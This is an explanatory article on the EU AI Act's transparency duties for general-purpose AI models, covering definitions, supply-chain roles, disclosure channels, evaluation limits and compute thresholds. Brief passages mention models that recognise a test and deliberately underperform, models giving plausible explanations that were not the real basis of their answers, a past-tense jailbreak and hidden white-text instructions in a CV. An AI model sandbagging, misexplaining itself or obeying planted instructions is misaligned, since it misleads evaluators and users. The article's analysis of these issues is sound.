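# Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models whose capabilities cannot be fully listed

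## General-purpose models and the people who need information about them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use the same model to draft contracts, translate letters, write software and summarise medical notes, though its developer may not have trained it specifically for any of these tasks. Transparency obligations for such models legally require developers to keep a record of how they made the model and what it can do, and to share parts of that record with others. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its obligations for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

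Product safety law normally starts from what a product is for. An inspector can test a lift because everyone agrees on what a lift should do. The AI Act treats finished AI products in much the same way. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and its "performance" as its ability to achieve that purpose. An inspector has no comparable standard for testing a model that can serve thousands of purposes. Lawmakers therefore required the developer to inform the companies that choose a purpose for the model, the authorities and, to a lesser extent, the public.

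### How developers make and adapt a model

The older kind of AI does one job. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default, for example, uses supervised learning. It collects past loan applications, labels each with its known outcome, and trains a model to reproduce the outcomes from the applications. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) treats supervised learning as the defining feature of task-specific AI, in which developers choose the task first and then express it in the training data. If the bank later wants to detect fraud, it usually builds another model from scratch.

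The developer of a general-purpose language model first pretrains it on a very large body of text. The model learns to predict either words that the developer has hidden or each next word from the words before it. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine its output, to make the correct word more probable. This is called self-supervision because the text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data. During pretraining, the model forms an internal representation of words and how they relate. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's generality to this representation, which users can draw on for tasks that nobody trained the model to do. They leave open whether the representation amounts to "meaning".

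Fine-tuning changes an existing model's parameters by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand well-answered customer letters. In one common variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the training makes the better-rated kinds more likely. The original developer does a good deal of fine-tuning before release, and other companies can do more afterwards. Much of the information problem arises because these companies can fine-tune the model without knowing how the developer built it, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the developer may not know that they are doing it or why.

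Prompting does not change a model's parameters. A prompt is the text someone gives the model when using it, which may be a single question or several pages of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation.

A company can also connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a database or an email account. The model then produces function calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding software carries out. This lets it send an email, for example, as well as draft one. Such products are often called AI agents. In answers to questions from companies, the European Commission explains that a model is a component, which becomes an AI system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. It writes that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply.

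### Evaluations and benchmarks

An evaluation tests how well a model or system performs, or how it affects people. The bank's model is fairly simple to evaluate. The bank holds back some past loans from training, has the model predict their outcomes and counts how often the predictions are right. It can also check whether the model wrongly rejects one group of borrowers more often than another. Wang and colleagues give three reasons why regulators could rely on tests like these: the target is obvious, the evaluator knows what sort of inputs the system will receive, and another evaluator with the same data can repeat the result.

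An evaluator of a general-purpose model has no such target and instead tests broad abilities, such as reasoning or language understanding. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which allows comparison between models. Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice or yes/no questions, while others set longer tasks, such as repairing a program. Wang and colleagues call the link between such scores and performance on particular real-world tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because prompts and fine-tuning can make the same model behave very differently on what looks like the same job. A benchmark score in a developer's documentation is therefore good evidence of how the model performs under test conditions, but weaker evidence of how a product built on it will perform.

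### The legal definition

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model in one long sentence. Its parts do different work:

- "An AI model": the definition covers the component, and the finished product falls under the separate definition of an AI system. A product that keeps the model's breadth, such as a general chatbot, is a "general-purpose AI system".
- Training "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale": the words "including where" come before this phrase, so it describes the typical case and is not a condition. Nor would self-supervision be enough, since developers also use it to build models for a single task.
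- "Significant generality" and the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently: this is the core of the definition. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside it, however much computing went into the training. So does a sound-effects model that can produce speech, but only speech that loses its thread within a short conversation.
- "Regardless of the way the model is placed on the market": a developer may offer the model for download, rent out access over the internet or release it inside an app, and none of this changes its status.
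- The possibility of integration into "a variety of downstream systems or applications": it is enough that other products could use the model.
- The exception for research, development and prototyping: it lasts until the developer places the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time.

Both out-of-scope examples come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission concedes that it is "not feasible" to list the capabilities a model must have to qualify. The definition also contains no number, and people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "wide range". For now, the Commission uses an indicative threshold of training compute combined with the type of output. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what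 the definition means.

### From the developer to the job applicant

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells access to its language model over the internet. A small software company uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A supermarket chain buys the tool to help fill warehouse jobs and rejects one applicant. Under the Act, the developer is the provider of the model, the software company is a downstream provider, and the supermarket is a deployer. The applicant is an "affected person", a term that Article 3 uses without defining. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses, so the Act regulates this product strictly.

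The developer knows what data went into the model, how the training ran and how the model scored on in-house evaluations, but it knows nothing about the warehouse jobs. If it had built a task-specific hiring model, it would probably have worked on it with the customer. Wang and colleagues think many of the final uses of a general-purpose model will be hard or impossible for its developer to foresee. The developer also lacks information about how the model fails in other people's products.

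The software company knows its own prompt, the screen that the recruiter sees and the sort of CV it expects. It has not seen the training data, and it may not know whether anyone tested the model on CVs in Polish or whether rankings shift when the applicant's name changes. It can and should test for these things itself. But testing from outside will not show what the training data contained, and may not reveal that the developer has replaced the model with a new version. The company needs information about the model's known weaknesses, the conditions under which the developer tested it and the uses that the developer forbids.

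The supermarket knows the jobs and the applicants, and it knows (or could find out) how closely its managers follow the ranking. Its only information about the model is what the software company passes on, mainly in the instructions for use. The supermarket needs to know what the tool is for, where it is unreliable and when a manager should overrule it.

An applicant rejected by a supermarket knows what their CV said and that they were rejected, but may not know that software was involved. The European Commission says that people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage, and gives hiring as an example. The applicant needs to know that a tool ranked the applications, and enough of the reasons to contest the result. Even complete documentation from the developer could not provide those reasons,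 because they depend on the model, the prompt and the supermarket's practices together.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, argues that AI supply chains are already more complex than the chain of roles lawmakers had in mind. Some firms only fine-tune other people's models. A developer that builds a product on its own model is also a downstream provider, and a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose can become its provider. Wang and colleagues note that, after fine-tuning, no one can cleanly separate the original model's contribution from the rest.

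They conclude that lawmakers should mostly regulate uses rather than models, since rules for models are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". This is a serious objection to setting safety requirements by model size, but it seems weaker against disclosure requirements. The software company cannot meet its duties about recruitment without facts that only the developer has, and Wang and colleagues themselves hold that developers, who keep control of the core components, should not escape responsibility for what happens downstream.

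### Three channels of disclosure

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026, sets out the developer's duties. The developer discloses information by three routes.

Developers must keep up-to-date technical documentation covering the model's training and testing process and its evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities can have the AI Office make the request for them. The AI Office and national authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

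Downstream providers get a separate set of documents, which the European Commission expects the developer to supply without waiting for a request. The documents must give these providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act, though the developer may protect its trade secrets. The duty also covers companies that "intend to integrate" the model, so the software company in the example can ask for the documents before committing to the model.

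The public gets a summary of the content that the developer used to train the model. Developers of open-source models must publish this summary too, although many are exempt from the other two duties.

The reasons for these obligations are in the preamble to the Act, chiefly in *Recital 101*. According to the recital, other companies build on these models and need a good understanding of them, both to integrate them into products and to meet their own obligations "under this or other regulations". Article 53 is narrower on the second point and mentions only obligations under the AI Act. A company that needs information about a model to comply with medical device law, for example, can cite the recital in support, but not the wording of Article 53.

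Recital 101 also covers the documentation for authorities, without giving a separate reason for it. It does not mention the public summary, which the European Commission connects with copyright because training data may include protected works. The summary was therefore never meant to explain what a model can do. This matters to the supermarket and the applicant because the summary is the only one of the three channels that reaches them directly. Anything else they learn about the model has to come through the software company.

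### When the duties apply

The first three dates below are from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The last two are from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
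| 2 August 2027 | Providers must comply for models that they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus did not change the definition of a general-purpose model. It postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. It delayed the rules for recruitment tools by sixteen months from their original date of 2 August 2026.

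The order of the dates has some odd effects. The software company can already demand documentation for a model released this year, and since August it has had a dedicated channel for reporting developers that break the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But if the company built its tool on a model from early 2025, the developer does not have to provide any documentation until August 2027. That documentation should help the company meet its high-risk duties, which begin four months later. Under the European Union's amended transition rule, a recruitment tool already on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt from those duties until its design changes significantly. The exception is a tool intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

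## Why a general-purpose model's capabilities cannot be listed in advance

No developer can write a complete account of what a general-purpose model can do, because there are too many possible tasks to test and the model's performance on each depends on how people set it up. A single paragraph would be enough to describe a bank's model for predicting loan defaults, which estimates whether a borrower will repay, with a known error rate, for applicants like those in the test data.

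### Target, scope and reproducibility

The developer of a single-task system defines the task before training the model. A test of that system then needs little extra work to have the three properties that Wang and colleagues look for: a clear target, a bounded scope and reproducible results.

A bank can check its predictor against its own records. A language model is trained to predict the next word, but people want to use the finished product for other tasks. Evaluators therefore test broad abilities and hope that a model with good scores will also be good at drafting contracts or ranking CVs.

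The bank also knows the scope of its system. Every input is a loan application, so a few thousand past applications represent future ones fairly well. A general-purpose model accepts any text, and often images and sound too. Choosing a single task narrows the range of inputs and uses less than one might expect, because each company adds its own prompt and perhaps its own fine-tuning, and its staff use the output in their own way. Wang and colleagues think that anyone who tests a model in isolation will almost inevitably miss these effects, which is one reason they prefer to regulate uses.

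Test results for a general-purpose model are reproducible only in a weaker sense, because small choices in the test can change them, and so can chance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on people. On one set of pattern puzzles, GPT-5 solved 54% when it could choose from eight answers and 60.5% when it had to write its own. Claude Sonnet 4's score on the same puzzles fell from 56% to 38.5%. In a game of finding tokens hidden in pictured boxes, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Another evaluator could reproduce such results only by using the same format and settings, with enough runs to average out chance variation.

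### Counting the combinations

An evaluator might divide a model's possible work into 50 types of task, 20 languages, 10 tools and 5 levels of difficulty. These illustrative numbers give 50 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 50,000 combinations, even though 20 languages is a low figure for Europe alone. One combination might be a moderately difficult task of ranking CVs in Polish using a database.

The evaluator must now decide how many tests to run on each combination. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Testing all 50,000 combinations to this standard takes 15 million tests.

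A computer could run and mark 15 million multiple-choice questions, but people mostly want letters, summaries and rankings from these models, and someone has to read those to mark them. At five minutes each, marking 15 million of them would take one person 1.25 million hours, or about 700 years of full-time work.

Even then the evaluator would have learned little. A failure rate of 1% means 1,000 failures in every 100,000 uses, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes ten times as many tests. The 95% confidence also applies to each combination separately. If every combination really failed 1% of the time, about 2,450 of the 50,000 would pass all 300 tests by chance. And the bound holds only for inputs like those the evaluator sampled. Testing 300 neatly typed CVs gives no bound for badly scanned ones, or for a CV in which the applicant has hidden instructions to the model in white text.

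### Whether a few abilities could replace the list

No sensible evaluator would test all 50,000 combinations, because a model that writes good Polish probably writes decent Czech, and one that can summarise a contract can probably summarise a lease. If a few underlying abilities explained most of a model's performance, the developer could measure those and readers could infer the rest.

Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden quantities behind correlated scores. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Earlier analyses disagreed on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues found three separable abilities in a sample of only 29 models, while another team found one general factor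 that accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used far more data, from over 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They compared several possible structures and chose a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this structure scored 0.95 at predicting answers the researchers had held back, against 0.90 for a general factor alone. They also found that improvement with scale on one benchmark can accompany worse performance on another. So general ability is real, at least statistically, but each benchmark also measures something specific to it.

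The bigger problem for the counter-view is that the 75% describes differences between models' scores across these ten benchmarks. A downstream provider has usually narrowed its choice to one or two models and wants to know how well each does a particular job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Nobody could have predicted that difference from a general ability score.

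In Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the combined score on the psychological tests correlated strongly with the benchmark average (r = 0.86, for ten models), but scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles had almost no correlation with it (r = 0.09). With so few models, neither figure is very reliable.

Knowing a model's general ability seems most useful for deciding where to test. It lets an evaluator skip many combinations that a strong model will almost certainly handle, and ability scales (discussed two sections below) try to make this systematic. But readers of the documentation mostly need to know about the exceptions, which a general score leaves out.

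### A capability belongs to a model and its set-up

Each combination's failure rate, which the count so far has treated as a single true value, depends on elicitation: the prompts, tools, extra computing or further training that someone uses to bring out what a model can do. A claim that a model can solve a problem is therefore a claim about the model with a certain prompt, certain tools and a certain amount of computing.

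The amount of computing a model uses can greatly affect its evaluation results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let the models work for much longer than evaluators usually allow, measuring the work in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and produces.

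| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

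The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is unsurprising, since the usual limit was already high. On HealthBench, however, a limit 625 times higher made almost no difference. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a standard correction for extra computing. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

The scoring was also generous, because a model could submit up to 999 answers to a problem and any correct one counted. In half the runs, the model got feedback on whether each answer was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without this feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The results therefore better show what a model can do for someone who can check its answers than for someone who has to trust the first one. A hacker can check them, because a break-in either works or fails. On 71 hacking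 exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the researchers did not find out how good they could get.

A model's capabilities also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work into steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect, or by 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so some of the gap may be due to the tools rather than how the scaffold organised the work. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points on the same questions. Starace also cites Pimpale and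 colleagues (2025), who got Claude Sonnet 3.5 to solve 33% of a set of programming tasks with little effort at elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

Starace found no pattern of better models needing less help, despite having predicted one before running the experiment. Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder questions. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, newer models generally did better with large budgets, so a low budget may hide more of a new model's capabilities than it did of an old one's.

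Elicitation seems to affect rankings less than scores. In research by Ndzomga (2026) that Starace describes, changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. This fits the evidence for a general factor. Stable rankings help a company choose the better of two models, but they are less helpful for deciding whether that model is good enough.

One success under recorded conditions shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the evaluator did not get the model to do it with the tools and budget available. If a developer writes that a model "cannot" do something, a downstream provider with better tools may soon prove the developer wrong.

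### The dispute over emergent abilities

Developers could prepare for new capabilities if they could predict them from smaller models. Researchers have argued about whether this is possible since 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that on some tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size or amount of training, when their scores rose well above it. If abilities really appear this way, developers cannot predict them by testing small models.

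Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the choice of metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that many benchmarks turn a continuous underlying score into a pass or a fail, so a score that climbs steadily can cross the pass mark suddenly. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and only a fully correct answer counts. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will complete 0.1% of the calculations. At 70% per step it will complete 3%, and at 90% it will complete 35%. Accuracy per step rises evenly, but the share of completed calculations stays near zero and then rises sharply.

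This explanation covers some of the cases. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that for some of the abilities Wei and colleagues listed, the jump becomes a gradual rise under more continuous measures. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues (2024) that points to real breaks in other cases.

The dispute matters less to a downstream provider than to the developer. A company whose product needs all ten steps to be right will experience the leap from 3% to 35%, however smoothly the accuracy of each step has risen. Schaeffer and colleagues' point helps the developer, which can track the smoother measure during training and anticipate the leap.

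How well developers can forecast a model's capabilities in practice is still unsettled. Some evidence is encouraging. In 2023, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from smaller models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute, although results on individual problems did not always improve with size. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites Krajewski and colleagues (2025), who found that under controlled conditions, accuracy often followed a simple curve as training compute grew. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on the benchmark it examined, such forecasts were useful only when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute.

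Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are more pessimistic. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, or followed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. Results on one set of common-sense questions followed a clean curve in one group's data but went up and down in another's. Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may make forecasting more reliable, as happened with training neural networks.

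These findings are compatible. A developer can often forecast an average score on an existing test for a model built much like its predecessors. Such forecasts help in planning a training run, but they do not produce a list of capabilities, because no one can extrapolate scores on a test that does not exist yet. The forecasts also concern the first stage of training, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have increasingly come from later training and from extra computing during use.

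### The evaluation gap

Even careful testing before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

Some of the gap comes from flaws in the tests. A model may have memorised a benchmark's answers during training, and most developers do not track or disclose whether this has happened. Multiple-choice questions sometimes let a model find the right answer by a shortcut. A better benchmark can fix flaws like these.

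Even an excellent benchmark leaves out part of the job. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent whose code worked but still needed a good deal of human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. They also describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. A downstream provider that wants a friendly customer-service assistant might easily fine-tune a model in the same way. The developer's benchmark results would then no longer describe the model the provider uses, and rerunning the same benchmarks would not reveal the difference.

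Some failures are hard to think of beforehand. Researchers found that they could get past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Evaluators can add this trick to their tests once someone discovers it, but the next trick will be different.

Bengio and colleagues mostly describe tests that overstate how useful systems are, but tests can also understate what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues' results show that a tight limit on computing can have this effect. A model that recognises a test and performs below its ability would also score too low, a problem discussed in a later section. Readers therefore cannot correct a benchmark score simply by lowering it. A company deciding whether to rely on a model should worry that the score is too high, while an authority looking for dangerous capabilities should worry that it is too low.

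### What a police force loses

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) examines the consequences for policing. Police forces were early users of single-task AI, such as systems that estimate whether someone will reoffend. Some had serious flaws, but people outside the police could investigate them because each system produced a score that could be compared with what happened later. Researchers could calculate error rates, compare them between ethnic groups and find out which facts about a person had raised the score. An officer could also treat the score as one piece of evidence and remain responsible for the decision.

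Suppose instead that an officer asks a general-purpose model to summarise a witness statement. The summary may mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. Bias may appear in word choice, such as calling one person "aggressive" and another "distressed", so there is no obvious error rate to compare between groups. The model will explain its choices if asked, but Relins and Birks cite experiments in which models gave plausible reasons that were not the real basis of their answers. To check the summary properly, the officer has to read the whole statement, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. The task may look like routine administration, but a supervisor may rely on the summary to decide whether a child needs protection.

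Relins and Birks conclude that police forces should pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for particular police tasks. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test a police tool. Their objection to human review seems too strong. Reading every statement would cancel the savings, but a force could avoid this by having experienced officers compare a random sample of 300 summaries with the original statements and count the serious omissions. The officers would disagree about some cases, as they do about colleagues' summaries, but the force would still get an approximate failure rate for one well-defined task, which is much of what it had with the older systems.

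That failure rate would apply only to one version of the model, with one prompt and one kind of statement. Relins and Birks point out that changes to a model's training can alter its biases in ways nobody can predict from the previous version. A force that uses the model over the internet may not notice such a change, so it would need the developer to tell it when to test again.

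## Deciding which models and developers the duties bind

A law requiring disclosure about general-purpose AI can define who must comply by model, by developer, or by use. A model rule applies to anyone who releases a model above a set size or ability. A developer rule applies to companies that meet a test, such as a revenue threshold, and covers whatever they build. A use rule applies to anyone who sells or runs AI for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants, whatever the underlying technology. The EU combines model rules with use rules, while California and New York combine model rules with developer rules.

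### Models, developers or uses

Wang and colleagues prefer rules on specific uses because the uses of a single general-purpose model have so little in common. A children's story written with the model may contain unsuitable content, a lawyer who drafts documents with it may expose a client's secrets, and a programmer may introduce security flaws. The older hiring, lending and tenant-screening tools all support decisions about people, so lawmakers could write one set of requirements on discrimination and notice for all of them. A rule for general-purpose models has to leave out such specifics and can cover only technical properties like size and training compute, which is why Wang and colleagues call these rules shallow.

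Wang and colleagues also expect companies to look for ways to avoid technical rules. EU law on genetically modified crops covers those that breeders alter with recombinant DNA technology, so seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The law doesn't cover the resulting crops, though Wang and colleagues think they may be at least as risky. A law tied to training compute could similarly encourage developers to use methods that need less of it.

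*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for placing duties on the model. A model acquires its capabilities in training, every product built on it inherits them, and no single product reveals all of them. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, which the developer controls. A rule on use applies to the person who makes the images, usually after the harm has occurred.

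Bargaining power is a further problem for disclosure. The software company in the earlier example needs facts that only the developer has, and it could ask for them in its contract. However, Wang and colleagues observe that only a few developers supply these models and that they have immense market power, so a small customer is unlikely to get terms that the developer does not offer everyone. A legal duty gives small customers the same claim to information as large ones. The documents may well lack detail because they will not deal with recruitment specifically, but the software company can supply that part itself.

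A rule that applies to developers rather than individual models makes it less important to measure each model. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) discusses developer-focused governance as one response to the weaknesses of compute thresholds. Such a rule covers a company with large revenues whatever training method it uses, and can cover models that the company never releases. But it would miss a start-up with a very capable model, and without a second test it would cover every trivial model that a large company makes.

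### Two sets of EU rules for one product

An AI agent is subject to both the rules for models and the rules for systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the duties may fall on different companies. The same is true of the CV tool. If the software company used its model to write product descriptions for the supermarket's website instead of ranking applicants, the company would no longer have high-risk duties, but the developer would still have to provide documentation for the model.

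Whether a finished AI system is high-risk depends partly on how its provider describes it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A general office assistant could then be high-risk because a manager might use it to rank job applicants.

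Under the draft guidelines, a recruitment tool that looks for discriminatory wording in job adverts is not high-risk. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a person has chosen may be exempt, but one that generates the required qualifications itself is high-risk.

### The 10²³ criterion

A company that has trained a model must first work out whether the model is general-purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it probably is if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, essentially additions and multiplications) and it can generate language (text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The criterion seems not to have changed, since Mayer Brown gave the same figure in July 2026. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.

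The threshold is based on a recital in the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission looked at eight unnamed models with roughly that many parameters and estimated that their training had taken between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP in its consultation draft, but raised it after deciding that the smaller models behind that figure, trained by academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent what the Act was meant to cover. The threshold therefore reflects how much compute developers typically use to train a model of this size, rather than a measurement of the point at which models become general.

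The list of output types has a clearer rationale. The Commission argues that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. The Commission also includes image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of visual output on request. A weather model does not meet this criterion, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

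The criterion is only indicative. A model below the threshold of 10²³ FLOP still meets the definition if it is general, and the speech transcriber mentioned earlier does not meet it even if it exceeds the threshold.

### Estimating training compute

For most large language models, a provider can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four.

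| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) | 8.4 × 10²² | No |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |

The last row shows one of the Commission's eight models. It has less than a tenth as many parameters as the 7-billion model, but it passes the threshold because its developer trained it on 18 times as much text.

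A careful provider of the 7-billion-parameter model would probably prepare the documentation even though the model's estimated training compute is below the threshold. The model has seven times the one billion parameters that the recital mentions. It also has the same size and amount of training data as the smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family of 2023, which people used for chat, summaries and much else. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in the estimate, and adding 30% to 8.4 × 10²² gives 1.09 × 10²³, which is above the threshold.

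The formula does not suit every type of model. A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission uses this method for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this gives about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. The criterion therefore covers far more models than most people have heard of.

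### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act itself sets the threshold for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with 110 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would fall just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Providers of models above it must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. They also lose the open-source exemption, so the classification affects who receives documentation.

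The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers reserve computing capacity in advance, so they may learn this before training starts.

For this threshold, providers must also count nearly all the compute that improved the model, not only the compute that directly adjusted its parameters, as they would for an ordinary general-purpose model. If a provider generated 100 private training examples and kept the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out testing, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate.

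A provider may use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot succeed by arguing that safety measures have removed the risk, because the Commission regards those measures as part of what the Act requires of such models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

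The definition's standard rises as the best models improve, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it, so over time more models will exceed it without being anywhere near the most advanced. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

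The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. A higher threshold would also return some open-source models to the exemption, so their developers would no longer owe documents to the companies that build on those models.

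### Which company is the provider

The provider is usually easy to identify. It is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. If a developer uploads its model to a website that hosts models, the provider is still the developer, not the website. When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator. Providers outside the EU have the same duties and must also appoint a representative inside it.

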